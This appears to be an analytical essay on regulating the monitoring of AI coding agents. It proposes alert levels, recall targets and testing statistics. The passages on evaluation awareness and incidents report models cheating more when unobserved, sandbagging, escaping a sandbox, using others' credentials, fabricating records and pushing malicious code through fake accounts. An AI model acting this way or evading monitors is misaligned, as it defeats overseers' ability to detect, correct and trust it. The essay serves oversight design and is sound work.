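Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside a typical frontier developer, reconstructed from public documents. This is the Oxford and SaferAI analysis that found human reviewers reading only a few dozen cases a week. One dangerous command in the analysis is a shutdown order issued after the agent has already done harm. A more accurate detector would not prevent that delay if the safety team had seen the problem but needed approval to act, or if the warning existed but sat in a queue.

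The table takes one failure for each decision from their analysis and adds the information that would reveal it.

| Decision | What could go wrong | What the overseer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent continue | The developer has changed the model, but the monitor's settings suit the old one | Which model is running, and whether the monitor has passed its tests with that model |
| Restrict it | The agent still holds a login issued before the restriction | Whether each of its old logins has stopped working |
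| Stop it | Programs that the agent started keep running | What it started, and whether all of it has stopped |
| Investigate | Automated filters removed the important evidence | What the original, unfiltered records contain |

STPA doesn't estimate how likely or severe hazards are, and Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank theirs because developers haven't published the incident data needed for such estimates. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably produce a different list. A language model generated about 250 detailed scenarios, and a second instance grouped these into roughly 30 types. The method makes it harder to overlook a hazard the way Boeing did with its single sensor, but a regulator couldn't assume the list was complete.

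### Setting the numbers

The deadline for an alert depends on how long an agent needs to do harm. Suppose an agent with a stolen password would take 60 minutes to copy something valuable. A responder needs 15 minutes to decide and the shutdown takes 10, so the alert has to arrive within 35 minutes. A safety margin of 15 minutes reduces this to 20.

If the next model works twice as fast, the theft takes 30 minutes. The response and shutdown still take 25, which leaves five minutes for the alert and no margin. The developer would have to detect the theft sooner, automate part of the decision or slow the agent down. Carlucci and colleagues propose slowing the agent, or holding back its outputs, whenever it can act faster than its overseers can detect and intervene.

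The required recall depends on how much harm a missed case could do, and the limit on false alarms depends on how many alerts the staff can handle. A coverage requirement should list the activities to be monitored as well as the share of traffic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the small unmonitored part of OpenAI's coding traffic was mainly in custom or local setups. An agent may have unusual access in those setups.

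### A specimen requirement

The following requirement is an illustration. No regulator has proposed it, and a real rule would need better evidence for its numbers. It applies to agents that can change code or run commands at an AI developer, and it has three alert levels.

| Level | What the agent has done | Decision | Deadline after the action | Minimum recall | Maximum false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
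| 1 | Broken a rule while staying within its permissions | Whether to investigate | 24 hours | 80% | 0.1% |
| 2 | Used access that nobody gave it, or misreported its work | Whether to restrict the agent | 20 minutes | 95% | 0.01% |
| 3 | Left its sandbox, weakened a monitor or joined other agents in unauthorised work | Whether to stop the whole run | 5 minutes | 99% | 0.001% |

When there is no alert, an agent may continue only while its monitor is known to work. Recall and false alarms have separate limits because a combined score such as g-mean² could hide a weakness in either.

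The remaining clauses set the conditions under which these limits apply.

| Clause | Illustrative wording | Could a developer show this in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Monitors cover every agent that uses tools, in training, testing and internal work, and every program it starts | Mostly, by comparing a list of workloads with records of computing use |
| Content | Each alert identifies the agent, the system, the login it used and whether it is still running | Yes, from system records |
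| Delivery | The alert reaches a named person who can stop the work | Yes, through unannounced drills |
| Speed | The deadlines hold at peak traffic | Probably for Levels 1 and 2, but public evidence is lacking for Level 3 |
| Accuracy | The limits hold separately for each type of visible violation | Partly, on staged cases |
| Aware agents | The limits hold when an agent knows about the monitor and has its own reason to avoid it | No accepted test |
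| Hidden ability | The developer detects any safety-test score more than five points below the model's real ability | No accepted test |
| Lost signal | If the monitor fails, or has not passed with the current model, the agent loses write and network access within five minutes | Yes, by switching the monitor off |

Level 3 is demanding. A person was reviewing OpenAI's September alert within about 18 minutes of the model's escape. That would have met the Level 2 deadline but not the Level 3 deadline for leaving a sandbox.

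The delivery clause would also require companies to name someone who can restrict a model. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents name only an authority who can let staff use a model before its full audit is complete.

The two clauses with no accepted test concern the failures that regulators most want to rule out. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes measuring monitorability as an open problem, despite OpenAI's large set of tests. UK AISI warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. A regulator could still include these clauses, but would have to say what a developer must do until a test exists.

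### How many tests are enough?

A monitor that catches every staged case may still miss some real ones. If it misses a share p of cases, its chance of catching all of n independent cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A monitor that misses 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a miss. So if a monitor passes all 300, an inspector can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of cases like those tested. In general, after n tests without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n.

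Demonstrating Level 1's recall of 80% would therefore take about 15 tests without a miss, Level 2's 95% about 60, and Level 3's 99% about 300. Demonstrating recall of at least 99.9% would take about 3,000.

Short tests often fail good monitors, though. A monitor with 97% recall is good enough for Level 2, but it has only a 16% chance of catching all 60 cases. With 1,000 cases, the regulator could allow up to 38 misses with the same confidence, and this monitor would pass about 94% of the time. A longer test costs more, but developers with adequate monitors would have good reason to prefer it.

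The formula also requires the tests to be independent. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 scenarios and produces 30 versions of each by changing names and details. If a monitor catches either all 30 versions of a scenario or none, the 3,000 tests provide no more evidence than 100. They bound the miss rate at about 3%, whereas 3,000 independent tests would bound it at about 0.1%.

The number of tests also grows with the number of situations. If the 1% limit had to hold separately for five types of misbehaviour under four severe conditions, the developer would need 6,000 cases. It could run fewer if it had evidence that the monitor performed similarly across types, but the results for sandbagging and sabotage show that performance can differ greatly.

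False alarms are a different problem. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of which involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate catches nine of the ten but also flags about 1,000 harmless sessions, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the reviews take about 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people. To make half of the alerts real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about nine in a million, which is close to the limit for Level 3.

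A developer can demonstrate a low false-alarm rate quite easily, because it has plenty of harmless sessions and reviewers can check every alert. Recall is harder to measure in real use, since nobody knows which bad sessions the monitor missed. In this example the monitor misses one bad session a day, and a random 5% check of unflagged sessions, like OpenAI's, would include only about 18 missed sessions in a year, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model.

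### Why a pass may not carry over

All of these calculations assume that the test cases resemble the cases the monitor will handle in use, which may be false if the model detects that it is being tested.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether agents respected warnings they came across while working. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

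Models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test measured than on whether they noticed it was a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts in which they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick and ignored it. When Hsu and Arnesen tested the cause experimentally, telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate. Naming the right objective raised the rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially.

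A test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. OpenAI notes that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models. It is less useful to a regulator with a fixed pass mark, who needs the score itself to be accurate. The study included only six models, and its test cases matched real ones only approximately.

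Newer models may behave better when they think they are being tested, as regulators fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reported an informal experiment that added a line to a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, so the contrast between the two models matters more than the exact figures.

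Anthropic has measured how often awareness of being tested influences its models' behaviour. Its researchers looked for signs of this awareness inside the models and judged that it shaped behaviour in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the company's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, a gap that cheema criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Without knowing the direction of the effect, an inspector can't correct a test score for it.

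Chinese models' awareness of tests rose from near zero to close to the level of US models within a few months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026). A regulator therefore couldn't avoid the problem of models recognizing tests by relying on models from other countries.

Experienced evaluators can disagree about why a model's behavior improved. Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer models behaved less aggressively than Mythos 5, which took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of the test. AISI has also said that its own sabotage tests are limited by evaluation awareness and the small number of scenarios they cover.

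An agent that recognises a test can affect the monitor's score in two ways. It may behave well, so the monitor has nothing to detect. Or it may treat the test as a game and misbehave more openly than it would in real work, which makes the monitor look better than it is. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports a further concern from Anthropic's 2026 risk report, that models may understand more about how their developers monitor them than researchers believe.

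Staged misbehaviour may also differ from real misbehaviour even if the model suspects nothing. To study sandbagging, researchers often train a model to do badly unless its prompt contains a password. *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of papers from December 2025, warns that this may make sandbagging look easier to detect than it would be if it arose naturally. The same training may make detection look harder than it would be for a model that reasons openly about its strategy. Because the error could go either way, an evaluator wouldn't know how to correct for it.

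A published test also becomes a target for developers. If a monitor's true miss rate is 1.5% and it must catch all 300 test cases to pass, it has about a 1% chance of passing. A developer that could take the test 20 times with fresh cases and report only the best result would have a 19% chance. This can happen without cheating, because engineers naturally keep the version that scored best. The regulator would therefore need to know about every attempt.

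Monitor scores can also fall sharply under harder tests, as a UK AISI study showed in November, according to Faisal's *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (2026).

### Making the evidence stronger

The simplest reply from supporters of function-based rules is to repeat the tests for every new model and whenever the developer makes a major change to the monitor. OpenAI accepts that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. It released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it would have had to test its monitors twice in one autumn. A lower score on the new model need not lead to a ban. METR suggests using measurements of monitors to decide how much and what kind of monitoring an agent needs. A developer could also give the agent less access.

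Outside evaluators could keep some tests secret and retire each one after use. This would stop developers from tuning a monitor to known cases, and would keep the cases out of later models' training data. A model could still notice that a situation looked artificial.

Tests built from real work are harder for a model to recognise as tests. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. For agents, a second model imitates the replies of the software they use, but OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those replies can still reveal the simulation. OpenAI also acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't obtain users' conversations because they are private. A regulator could have the developer run outside evaluators' tests on its own data and let an assessor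 watch.

Rare failures need a more active search. OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to look for situations in which a model misbehaves, and the agents adjust each attempt based on the last. They have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. The developer can then check whether its monitors would have caught these cases. However, the share caught doesn't measure a monitor's recall in ordinary use, because the auditors deliberately looked for unusual cases.

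An assessor could test a live system by having a harmless program imitate an agent's forbidden login and timing how long a person takes to cut off access. The model's awareness of tests doesn't matter because the model isn't involved. For the same reason, the exercise can't show whether the monitor would recognise misconduct that a model was trying to disguise. Qualification could therefore combine frequent live drills, which test whether alerts arrive and how quickly people respond, with separate, less certain tests of what share of misconduct the monitor detects.

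### When the signal is lost

A rule can also limit the harm from an undetected failure by restricting the agent whenever its monitor can't provide the required information. In Carlucci and colleagues' statement of this principle, if a model's abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle, the developer must either improve the safeguards or confine the model to work they can cover.

Some organisations have voluntarily restricted their work when safeguards fell short. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident until it had strengthened its security. OpenAI reports in its account of managing frontier risk that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI also plans to terminate inadequately monitored workloads. A rule would make such restrictions compulsory.

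If a monitor has to send a signal every minute, it's easy to notice when it stops working. It's harder to notice when a monitor still runs but has too little evidence to judge, for instance because the model now writes very little reasoning. The developer could track how often this happens and repeat the monitor's recall tests when it becomes more frequent. A failed or overdue test would then trigger the same restriction as a monitor that has stopped working.

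The restriction needs some care because stopping an agent suddenly can do damage. Carlucci and colleagues give the example of a shutdown that interrupts an operation between its destructive and constructive phases, such as after an agent has deleted an old database but before it has written the new one. They also warn that unnecessary shutdowns can make staff less willing to order the next one. The specimen therefore removes write and network access first, and developers would need to design long tasks so that an agent can pause safely.

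Default restrictions also give developers a commercial reason to maintain their monitors. If agents lose access within five minutes of a monitoring failure, the whole research team wants the monitoring fixed, whereas if the agents could keep working, the repair would compete with other engineering tasks. The same pressure could lead someone to weaken the test that triggers the restriction, so neither the research team nor its agents should be able to change that test.

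### The same problem under other rules

A design-based rule is easier to check, because a model's awareness of tests can't change its calculated depth or the records of its training. But sampling those records may not be enough to verify a ban on training against the chain of thought. If an auditor examines 3,000 randomly chosen training attempts and finds no exposed reasoning, exposure probably affected less than 0.1% of attempts, but in a run of 100 million that could still be up to 100,000 attempts. An automatic detector that checks every attempt would avoid this problem.

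But these checks show only that the developer followed the design rule. To show that a depth limit keeps models monitorable, a regulator would need to measure monitors' recall on models above and below it, and would face the same doubts about staged cases. The regulator could do this research once for a whole class of models instead of requiring every developer to repeat it. The result would hold only until models within the limit learned to do more without writing out their reasoning.

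Under an argument-based rule, the developer can use several kinds of evidence and explain how they fit together. Anthropic, for example, is basing its evaluations on real internal transcripts to make them more realistic, but also intends to maintain parallel lines of argument. A developer with no test for hidden ability could argue that its safeguards would be sufficient even if the model were much more capable than it appeared. A simple pass mark wouldn't work for this clause, because nobody can test it directly.

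The argument doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to support a numerical claim. A developer that says its monitor misses at most 1% of cases still needs about 300 independent successes, and has to explain why those cases represent real use. Reviewers may reasonably disagree about that explanation, so the regulator would have to decide in advance who settles the disagreement and whether the agent may keep working in the meantime.
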